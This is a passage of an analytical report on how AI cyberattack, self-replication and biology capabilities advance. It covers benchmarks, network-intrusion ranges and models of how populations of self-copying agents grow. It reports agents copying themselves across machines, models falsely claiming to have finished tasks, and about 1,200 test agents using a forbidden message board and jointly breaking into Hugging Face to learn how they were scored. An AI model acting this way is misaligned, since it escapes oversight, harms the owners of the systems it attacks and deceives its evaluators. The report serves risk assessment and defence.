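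Under the same assumptions, Opus 4.6 would complete the range in 22% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 46%. In ten attempts each, Opus 4.6 never completed it and Mythos Preview completed it three times. The later steps may be harder than the earlier ones, but with so few attempts the shortfall could be luck.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Luck could explain the improvement on The Last Ones. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the newer one would get at least six of the nine nearly one time in five. The success on Cooling Tower makes luck a less likely explanation. AISI concludes that a later version of the same model can sometimes bring a notable jump, without a new model.

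Someone who tested only the earlier checkpoint would therefore have underestimated the model Anthropic's partners were using. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports that the company's staff had an early version from 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic described a "striking leap" in cyber capabilities and decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and fix flaws in that software first. AISI called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In discussing Mythos and GPT-5.5, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote that frontier capabilities "remain on trend".

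Two analyses address the disagreement by measuring models against trends. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and compares each model with the linear trend the best models had followed since early 2025. *How good is Mythos?* fits a separate trend to each benchmark, calculates how many months ahead Mythos is on each, and takes the median.

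| | Epoch AI | *How good is Mythos?* |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's lead over the trend | 7 months (90% interval 3 to 13) | 0.75 months (90th percentile 2.6) |
| GPT-5.5's lead over the trend | 3 months (90% interval 1 to 5) | 1.36 months (90th percentile 4.8) |
| Version of Mythos Preview | the one partners received in April | mostly an earlier checkpoint |
| Main subject of the tests | exploiting known flaws | a mixture, including defence |

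Much of the gap comes from which version was tested. Epoch AI agrees that the earlier checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5. The stronger version did better, but AISI's newer results for it came too late to be included in the pooled estimate.

Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?* relies heavily on CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%, almost exactly on trend. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is close to saturated, partly because some of its task descriptions are too vague for any model to succeed as intended. Two newer and harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, clearly separated the two models and produced much of the jump in Epoch AI's index. A median across benchmarks is also barely affected by a large gain on a minority of tests. This helps if those tests are flawed, but it hides a real difference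 if they are the only ones hard enough to show it.

All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the whole jump, because Mythos Preview also made a large gain on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit. ExploitBench scores a model on a 16-level scale according to how much control over the target it achieves.

Both estimates also depend on how the models are dated. *How good is Mythos?* objects that Mythos Preview is dated from its announcement, while other models are dated from their public release. A later date would shrink its lead, but dating it from its first use inside Anthropic would lengthen the lead by about six weeks.

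Epoch AI's estimate of seven months is the better guide to the version that partners received, because it uses results from that version and tests on which strong models still scored differently. The estimate is uncertain, though, and the low end of its interval is not far above the top of the rival estimate's interval. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a seven-month lead is about one and a half doublings, or nearly a threefold gain in horizon.

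#### Finding flaws

A cyberattack usually requires finding a flaw in some software and then exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. The seven-month jump concerns only exploitation. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations had reported. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

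Spending rose at the same time, which may explain part of this apparent jump. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search. The security company AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

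Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in judging which ones are real and serious. That could still matter a great deal when checking reports is the bottleneck. Suppose a team has time to check 100 reported flaws a week. If the share of reports that are real rises from 10% to 80%, the team finds 80 real flaws a week instead of 10, even if the model is no better at noticing flaws. Cloudflare, one of the partners, also noticed that the model raised few false alarms. Epoch AI partly attributes this to the model's skill at exploitation, since a working exploit shows that the flaw is real.

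#### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. According to SecurityWeek, it matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with about a third of the output tokens. On this benchmark at least, OpenAI caught up in about three months. If Mythos Preview had been seven months ahead of the trend, progress at the old pace would not have reached its level until November.

Other tests showed less progress. Sol found flaws in the code of two web browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyberattack abilities, found Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. Irregular measured a much larger change in the next model.

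### GPT-6 Astra before and after

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's September model with Sol on three sets of tests. FrontierCyber uses current, real software and hardware with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench consists of long, multi-stage attacks, and the third set contains short tasks that isolate particular skills.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |
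| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks, attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks, avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

The gains are large and cover different kinds of test, so a quirk in one benchmark can't explain them. They are also uneven, as neither model solved an elite challenge and Astra was no better than Sol at avoiding detection. Irregular's predicted difficulty labels were a poor guide to how either model would perform. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on the easy ones than on the medium or hard ones.

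The size of the jump depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Astra's 59% on CyScenarioBench is 32 percentage points above the score of Sol, OpenAI's previous model, but only 22 points above the best previous score. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 set that score, 36.7%, in June, according to Epoch AI. The 22-point gain is the better measure of how quickly the most dangerous model available is improving. A developer planning tests of its own models needs to know the gain over its own previous model, which for OpenAI was 32 points.

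OpenAI's models improved only slightly between GPT-5.5 in the spring and Sol in July, then greatly between Sol and Astra in September. The pace over the whole period was less startling than in those last two months, but a tester who had used the first improvement to predict the second would have badly underestimated it.

Lower scores on long tasks are partly to be expected, because a long attack succeeds only if every step does. With a success rate of 85% per step, an eight-step attack would succeed 27% of the time, which happens to be Sol's score on the long scenarios. But Astra had perfect scores on the short tasks, which by the same reasoning would predict 100% on the long ones, and it reached only 59%. The long scenarios must also require something that the short tasks don't measure, such as planning or recovering from a failed approach. With only the short tasks, a tester would have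 seen both models score close to the maximum and missed most of the difference between them.

#### The "Critical" rating

OpenAI sorts models by how much harm their abilities could do, and "Critical" is its highest level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated all earlier models lower. In August it reported that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached it.

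Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers during training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on the new version and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Astra still did much better than Sol on the new flaws and used far fewer tokens. The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't measure contamination precisely, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit.

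Astra has much less room to improve on ExploitGym than its score suggests. The benchmark's creators estimate, according to Epoch AI, that only 60–70% of its flaws can be exploited in the way it requires. If the ceiling is 65%, Astra achieved about two-thirds of the possible score.

OpenAI relied on experts as well as benchmarks. In the experts' assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and built complete working attacks from them. Sol had failed to do this for browsers in its own tests. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two organisations tested different systems, and neither "hardened" nor "many" has an exact meaning, so they could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same model. A rating of this kind also changes all at once, so the move from the second-highest level to the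 highest does not show how far past the line Astra went or how close Sol had been to it.

### Zero Energy

After models had solved both of its first ranges, AISI built harder ones. One of them, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The earlier ranges contained a planted route for the attacker. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model has to find a way through that the designers did not know about.

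GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the range. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

This result is hard to place on a trend because AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. But a rough calculation suggests that GPT-6 Astra was well ahead. Suppose Sol was unlucky and its real chance of success was as high as 25%. Astra's eleven successes in a row would be surprising if its own chance were below about 76%. If the attack consists of many equally reliable steps, going from 25% to 76% means cutting the failure rate per step to a fifth, or halving it a little over twice. If each halving corresponds to one doubling of METR's time horizon,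 which has recently taken 3.6 months, that is about eight months of progress. OpenAI released the two models about two months apart, so Astra would be around six months ahead of trend even on assumptions that favour Sol.

However, the steps are probably not equally hard. AISI reports that both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. If one stage of the attack was impossible without this ability, gaining it could have raised the success rate from near zero to near 100%. In that case, one necessary skill did jump, but we can infer little from the result about how much the others improved.

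The amount of computing may also have mattered. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Astra uses tokens more efficiently, and a test that stops every model at a fixed point turns a difference in efficiency into a difference between success and failure.

Two models that succeed every time can still differ in cost and speed. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model cut both by more than 60%, an improvement that would be missed by recording only whether the model got in. Most of the headlines were about the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but that run was far from typical.

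#### How much the test shows about real networks

Several features of the test made the models' task easier than a real attack:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions, so the results describe what the models can do and not what an ordinary user could get them to do.
- The range had automatic security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding to the attack.
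- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. In effect, they began as an attacker who had already gained a foothold.

If all three models had the same head start, the error can't explain why Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded. But the error does make the test weaker evidence of whether models can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

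Other differences could make Zero Energy either easier or harder to attack than a real network. It is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or human users, so a model has less to search but also fewer possible ways in. The models also had no internet access. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test shows only that a model can do at least that much.

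The NCSC reviewed the range's design, and its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), treats the result as a break with the past. The NCSC thinks the latest models could possibly, and perhaps probably, compromise some British company networks, especially those that do not meet its basic security standards. It expects defenders could detect most such attacks if they were looking. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC does not consider the result proof that AI can now reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

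"Step change" reasonably describes what defenders must now plan for. In April, the best model could sometimes take over a small network with a planted weakness, and by November two models could reliably take over a better-protected network without such help. The phrase is less accurate if it means nobody could have foreseen the change. AISI had revised its forecasts upwards several times during the year, and each revision suggested that the older trend was too slow.

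The NCSC's rough estimate is that models anyone can download will reach a comparable level during 2027, since they have recently trailed the best models by four to six months. Safeguards on a company's own service cannot protect against a model that attackers run on their own computers.

### What may have caused the jumps

Several of the features that explain jumps elsewhere seem to be at work in cyberattack, but they don't all apply to every result.

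Long chains of steps and all-or-nothing scoring explain part of the jump on the ranges. On The Last Ones, the share of full successes rose from zero to three in ten, while the average number of completed steps rose by about a third. These two factors explain less of the gain on tests with partial credit, such as ExploitBench, or of Astra's rise from 14% to 63% on FrontierCyber's easy challenges. Models improved a great deal on those tests in a short time, however the results are scored.

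Searching for flaws works in the opposite way to a chained task, because one success among many attempts is enough. If one attempt finds a serious flaw with probability p, then

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. A better model with a 2% chance needs only about half as many attempts for the same result. For anyone with a large budget, the better model lowers the cost but doesn't make anything newly possible. This may be why Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploiting flaws but not in finding them, since older models could make up for being worse at finding flaws with more attempts. A sudden rise in spending can also produce a sudden rise in discoveries, even if the models don't change.

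Repeated attempts are less useful against a defended network. A person searching a copy of a program for flaws can fail a thousand times unnoticed, but a failed attack on a live company may set off an alarm. AISI's early ranges did not penalize models for setting off alarms. Astra's score of 52% for avoiding detection could therefore matter more in a real attack than its other scores. If an attack had to go unnoticed at three separate points, with a 52% chance at each, only about one in seven would succeed. Detection may now be the bottleneck, in which case a model that learned to avoid it could become much more dangerous without improving at anything else. This skill is still worth tracking, even though the score did not change from Sol to Astra.

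Model size is another plausible cause, at least for Mythos Preview, which was larger than Anthropic's earlier models. According to AISI scores reproduced on the blog monkfrom.earth, an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview got 68.6% on AISI's expert-level tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic released soon afterwards, got 48.6%. If better training methods alone had produced the gain, Opus 4.7 should have shared more of it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and each score has a margin of error of about eight to ten points. If size was the main cause, the jump should recur only when developers introduce another much larger model. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's general gains to factors other than AI speeding up its research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

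Bigger token budgets have a more gradual effect. With a hundred million tokens, a model can test many ideas, abandon failures and try again, which makes each stage of a long attack more reliable. Testers miss this gain if they keep the budget fixed, but if they raise it, part of the improvement they see comes from the extra spending. An attacker would care about the combined effect. A fair comparison therefore needs several budgets, as in AISI's graphs of how many steps each model completes for a given number of tokens. *How good is Mythos?* also compares models at equal cost. GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper per token than Mythos Preview, so it looks stronger at equal cost than at an equal number of tokens.

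Outside tests, the clearest effect so far has been on defence. By November large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. Some of the most capable models were available only to approved users, and a model that can break into networks does so only when someone uses it for that or when it acts without permission, as in the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. The head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, nevertheless warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. Old weaknesses that attackers once had no time to look for are now easy to find,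 and organisations that haven't fixed theirs could face many more attacks even if models stopped improving.

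## Autonomous replication

An AI system replicates autonomously when it obtains computing resources, copies itself onto them and keeps the copies running without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the copy to be complete and working, including the model's weights (its parameters), application code and software environment. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but anyone trying to stop copies spreading elsewhere would have to find and disable every one.

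Breaking into computers is one way to obtain resources, so recent gains in hacking ability matter here too. But a break-in doesn't produce a working copy, and a few working copies soon disappear if people shut them down faster than they multiply. Steady improvement could therefore have a sudden effect when a model first manages the whole process of copying itself, and again when its copies first multiply faster than they disappear.

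### Testing the parts

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a benchmark from 2025, divides replication into four abilities:

- obtaining the model's weights from wherever its developer keeps them
- obtaining money or computers
- setting up a working copy on a new computer
- keeping access to that computer and staying out of human control for long periods.

The benchmark has 65 tasks in 20 families, ranging from opening a simulated account with a cloud provider to setting up a copy of the model that can then set up another. AISI tested seven leading models. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest variants, it met that threshold in 9 families. Models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a suitable computer. They all failed a simple version of the identity check that financial companies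 use, and they struggled to set up lasting copies from scratch or to get model weights past realistic security.

Counting a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds greatly raises the measured success rate. A model that succeeds at a task 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If replication took four such stages, a model with ten tries at each would complete all four about 7% of the time. With one try at each, it would complete them about once in 42,000 attempts. As with hacking, the single-try figure is the better guide if one failure can alert a defender.

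Evaluations can also underestimate what models can do. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, or identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue. A low score can therefore reflect a failure to attempt the task as well as an inability to do it.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that several of the component abilities were improving, though only in controlled and simplified environments. The trade publication Hyperight reports that two leading models reached a 60% success rate in the institute's replication tests. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier result of 15 families out of 20, which is the number of families on which a model passed a threshold. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute saw no evidence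 of harmful or spontaneous behaviour of this kind.

#### The Fudan claim

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University announced that two openly available models had crossed the "red line" of self-replication, succeeding in 50% and 90% of trials. The models were given access to their own weights and a place to copy them, so they didn't have to steal anything, find a computer or hide. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique on LessWrong, accepts that the models copied themselves to another filesystem and adapted when something went wrong, but notes that this fell short of METR's standard for autonomous replication.

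*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares a follow-up to the Fudan work with RepliBench. It rates the follow-up as weak evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. The two results conflict less than these ratings suggest, since RepliBench required models to do much more. Neither study showed a model replicating for long against realistic obstacles.

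### Testing the whole process

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that is more demanding because it includes a break-in. Researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, told agents to hack into a computer, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and get the copy answering requests. Claude and GPT models can't reach their own weights, so they copied an open model from the Qwen family instead. The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused.

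| Model | Release | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% (2 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% (6 of 37) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% (29 of 36) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% (0 of 47) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% (0 of 85) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% (12 of 36) |

This is a chained task, so we should expect some abruptness. Air and colleagues recorded eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying. If the milestones were equally hard, Claude's failure rate on each fell from 30% to 20% in the first six months and then to less than 3% in the next three. The length of the chain therefore doesn't explain the whole jump between the last two Claude models.

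The models often gained control of the target but failed to copy themselves. One Qwen model gained full control in 64% of its attempts. The second agent it started to do the copying found the model files in only 26% of attempts, and 19% ended with a working copy. A smaller Qwen model gained full control in 36% of attempts and never produced a copy. Its successor, with the same number of parameters, gained control in 81% and produced a copy in 13%. A test of hacking alone would have shown the success rate roughly doubling between these two models, but not the change from no replication to some.

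The same thing can happen with RepliBench's four abilities. Suppose that over several releases a model's success rate on three of them rises from 40% to 90%, while the fourth stays at 2%. The average score climbs steadily from about 31% to 68%, yet the model completes the whole process less than 2% of the time. If the next release raises the fourth ability to 80%, the average rises to 88%, and the success rate on the whole process jumps to 58%. The fourth ability was a bottleneck, like the most tightly coupled part of a machine, and the average score barely reflected how much depended on it.

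#### Ways around a bottleneck

A bottleneck can also disappear without any improvement in the weak skill if the model finds a route that doesn't need it. Every model failed RepliBench's identity check, but a model only has to pass one to use the financial system, and a model that takes over other people's computers doesn't need a bank account. Stealing weights from a well-guarded company is hard, but an open model's weights are already on the internet. In a few of Palisade's trials, the agent downloaded the weights instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested it.

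Some agents may be able to skip copying weights, one of the harder steps in replication. *Personality self-replicators* points out that OpenClaw and similar agents consist of text files, around 50 kilobytes in total, which give a general-purpose model its instructions and memory. Such an agent could spread by copying those files and buying or stealing access to a model that somebody else runs. It would depend on that provider, which could cut it off.

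This weakens one use of component tests. AISI argued that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, at least under AISI's account of what replication requires. The argument is sound as long as the list of requirements is right, but that list can become outdated sooner than the test scores do.

#### Easy targets and cheap devices

Palisade's targets were much easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Each had one simple flaw and no further defences, and a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* considered them too weakly defended to reveal much about real systems. Experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that model weights are large, so defenders have a good chance of noticing someone moving them. They worried more about criminals using AI agents than about agents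 acting on their own.

The copies did work, though, and could make further copies. In one trial, Air and colleagues gave a single instruction to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the start. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes another research prototype that takes over computers and uses their processors to run the AI model that attacks the next ones.

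Badly defended targets are also common outside laboratories. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests on cheap internet-connected devices, such as off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware Anthropic tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in tests that Anthropic had simplified by removing some of the security steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026).

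In October, Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. They thought replicators small enough to run on such devices might follow soon after. Their forecast extrapolates from performance on a whole chain of steps, so it could be too early or too late if one hard step is the bottleneck.

### When a population of copies grows

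A model that can copy itself has passed the first of the two points, but its population will still die out unless each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone shuts it down or it runs out of money. The critical mass of a nuclear explosive is the same kind of threshold, above which each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt a standard model of animal populations to this problem. In the simplest version, every copy makes one attempt to spread in each period, and

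average successors per copy = success rate × copies gained per success ÷ share of copies lost per period

Suppose a thousand copies each make one attempt a day, and each success adds one copy. The table gives the expected population after a year.

| Success rate per attempt | Copies lost per day | Successors per copy | Copies after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10% | 0.90 | 26 |
| 11% | 10% | 1.10 | 38,000 |
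| 11% | 12% | 0.92 | 26 |

A two-percentage-point difference in the success rate separates a population of copies that has almost vanished from one that has grown 38-fold. Testers would struggle to detect that difference, because chance alone typically shifts the result of a hundred trials by about three points. They would also need to know how fast copies disappear, which depends on defenders and can't be measured by testing the model.

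Even so, growth just above the threshold can be slow. At a success rate of 11%, the population in the example grows by 1% a day and takes about ten weeks to double. The growth rate depends on how far the success rate is above the threshold and how long each attempt takes. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a replicator on household devices might double in a matter of days. With a doubling time of five days, one copy would become a million in about a hundred days, if it didn't run out of suitable devices first.

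Luck also matters while there are few copies. In the second row of the table, a population that starts from one copy has about a 91% chance of dying out, because the first few copies may all disappear before any succeeds. With ten copies the chance is about 39%, and with a hundred it is less than one in ten thousand. So even if several escapes of a few copies each had failed, the next one could still succeed.

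In Palisade's tests, copies of the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of their attacks on the next target in the second generation and 6% in the third. At 6%, a copy would need roughly 17 attempts on average to leave one successor, and it would have to make them before anyone shut it down. Seventeen attempts is not many for a program that can run day and night, but most real computers would be harder to break into than Palisade's targets.

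#### How defenders change the rate

In the third row of the table, defenders remove 12% of the copies each day instead of 10%, and a population that was growing by 1% a day shrinks by 1% a day. Defenders can be slow to find some copies, as long as they find copies faster than new ones appear. Fixing the flaws that copies exploit also works, because it lowers their success rate.

Such defensive gains may not last against AI. An ordinary computer worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so it stops spreading once most owners have fixed the flaws it uses. An AI model can study an unfamiliar device and look for another way in. If defenders push the number of successors per copy just below one, it might therefore rise again as the copies adapt or somebody releases a better open model.

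As a population of copies spreads, it also uses up the easiest targets and attracts more attention, so successes become rarer and losses more common. The average number of successors per copy may then fall to one, which would hold the population steady. How much harm that population would do depends mostly on its size and on what the copies can do.

### How large a rogue population could become

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) examines agents that acquire resources, multiply and evade shutdown until there are enough of them to do serious damage. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that authorities probably couldn't practically shut down rogue agents running on hidden groups of computers. If so, the size of the population would depend mainly on how much computing power the agents could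 buy or steal.

Computing power is also the basis of a strong objection. The most capable models need expensive processors, which are relatively few and whose owners have good reason to watch them. Small models can run on cheap devices that nobody watches, but they fail more often and run slowly there. A population of replicating models would have to accept one of these handicaps, although the second shrinks as small models improve.

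METR itself gave the threat a lower priority. It dropped plans for a separate test threshold for rogue replication and concentrated on more basic abilities, such as adapting to new problems and working independently. Developers have also lowered its priority. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards in its safety policy, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the policy's thresholds for stronger safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer decides whether a model can be released.

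This is reasonable if replication requires so much general ability that other tests will detect the danger first. The evidence is mixed. In 2026 METR studied whether models could run unauthorised copies of themselves inside AI companies, and Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, reports that they were still very weak at key parts of this. That supports METR's priorities where defences are strong. On badly defended machines, however, a 27-billion-parameter model that fits on a single data-centre processor did as well in Palisade's test as GPT-5.4, which was one of the strongest models available at its release. A model could therefore become able to replicate across neglected devices while its results on general tests are still unremarkable, and testers who watch only the strongest models might miss it.

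### Agents that work together

So far, each copy has worked alone, and under that assumption a large population grows or shrinks at the same percentage rate as a small one. Crawley and Tanaka show that this changes if copies cooperate. When they divide up the search for a way in and share what they find, a larger group succeeds more often, so a population can shrink when it is small and grow when it is large. Ecologists know the same effect from animals that survive better in groups. In the model, the success rate of a group of N agents is

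p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N ÷ N₀)^−β

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents that somebody has tested, and β measures how much the agents gain from cooperating. Suppose testers find a success rate of 10% with 16 agents, and the population needs 20% to replace its losses. If β is 0.035, each doubling of the group removes only about 2.4% of the remaining failures. A group of more than about 463 agents would nevertheless grow, although the model itself is exactly the one that passed the test.

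The critical size is very sensitive to β. Halving β would raise the critical size to about 13,400 agents, and doubling β would lower it to about 86. Nobody has measured β for replication. The closest published results are for other tasks, such as reproducing software, where success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published tests of groups on cybersecurity tasks have used at most 16 agents. They present their model as a way to think about the problem and don't claim that any current population is close to the threshold.

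Agents can form a large group without anyone intending it. In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board they had no permission to use, and that about 700 joined the attack. They shared weaknesses they had discovered and coordinated their work, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

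The group grew by recruiting agents that were already running, not by setting up new copies on other computers, so this was not replication. But the group's growth undermines a common assumption in testing, that agents started separately will act separately. A developer who tests agents one at a time may be measuring a smaller group than the one that will later attempt the task.

The break-in also suggests that defenders may catch a larger share of agents when there are more of them, because a large group leaves more traces than a single agent. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, describes tens of thousands of automated actions against Hugging Face, which the company detected and analysed largely with its own AI tools. Crawley and Tanaka's simple model assumes instead that the share of agents lost stays the same however many there are. If losses rise faster with the size of the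 group than successes do, there may be no size at which the population starts to grow.

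## Help with biological weapons

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, practical skill, materials and time, and AI models have mainly made the knowledge easier to get. In 2025 they began to outscore specialists on a difficult virology test. That summer, in a real laboratory, novices with access to some of the same models completed the core work no more often than novices without AI.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

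The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical work in virology laboratories. Many ask what has gone wrong with an experiment, and some include images. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, designed it to cover tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually pick up by doing the work. The test excludes openly hazardous material. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the questions they answered.

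A model gets credit for a question only if it selects all the correct options, which exaggerates differences in the same way as a chained task. If every question had five options and each needed a separate judgement, the experts' score would mean they judged about 74% of options correctly, and o3's would mean it judged about 85% correctly. That is still a clear lead, but a smaller one than a doubled score suggests.

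Scores kept rising until the spring of 2026. In April a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, more than any expert who had taken the test, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%. Scores have hardly changed since. Anthropic reports 59% for Claude Mythos 5, 55% for Claude Opus 5 and 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The order of these three means little, because Anthropic had recently updated its version of the test, and on the old version Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. Scores may have levelled off because models are gaining this kind of knowledge more slowly, or because many of the remaining questions are flawed or unusually hard.

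Refusals make some comparisons less reliable. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a related SecureBio test about especially dangerous human pathogens, so its high score on the rest is based on a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

AI models' biological abilities have not jumped recently the way their cyberattack abilities have. GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the models that made the jump in cyberattack, but SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in its biological abilities and no distinct step change. A developer therefore can't assume that an unexpected jump in one dangerous field will come with one in another.

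### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI.

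The three core tasks stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus without being told how to do it or which supplies to choose.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% (53 of 77) | 55.3% (42 of 76) |
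| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

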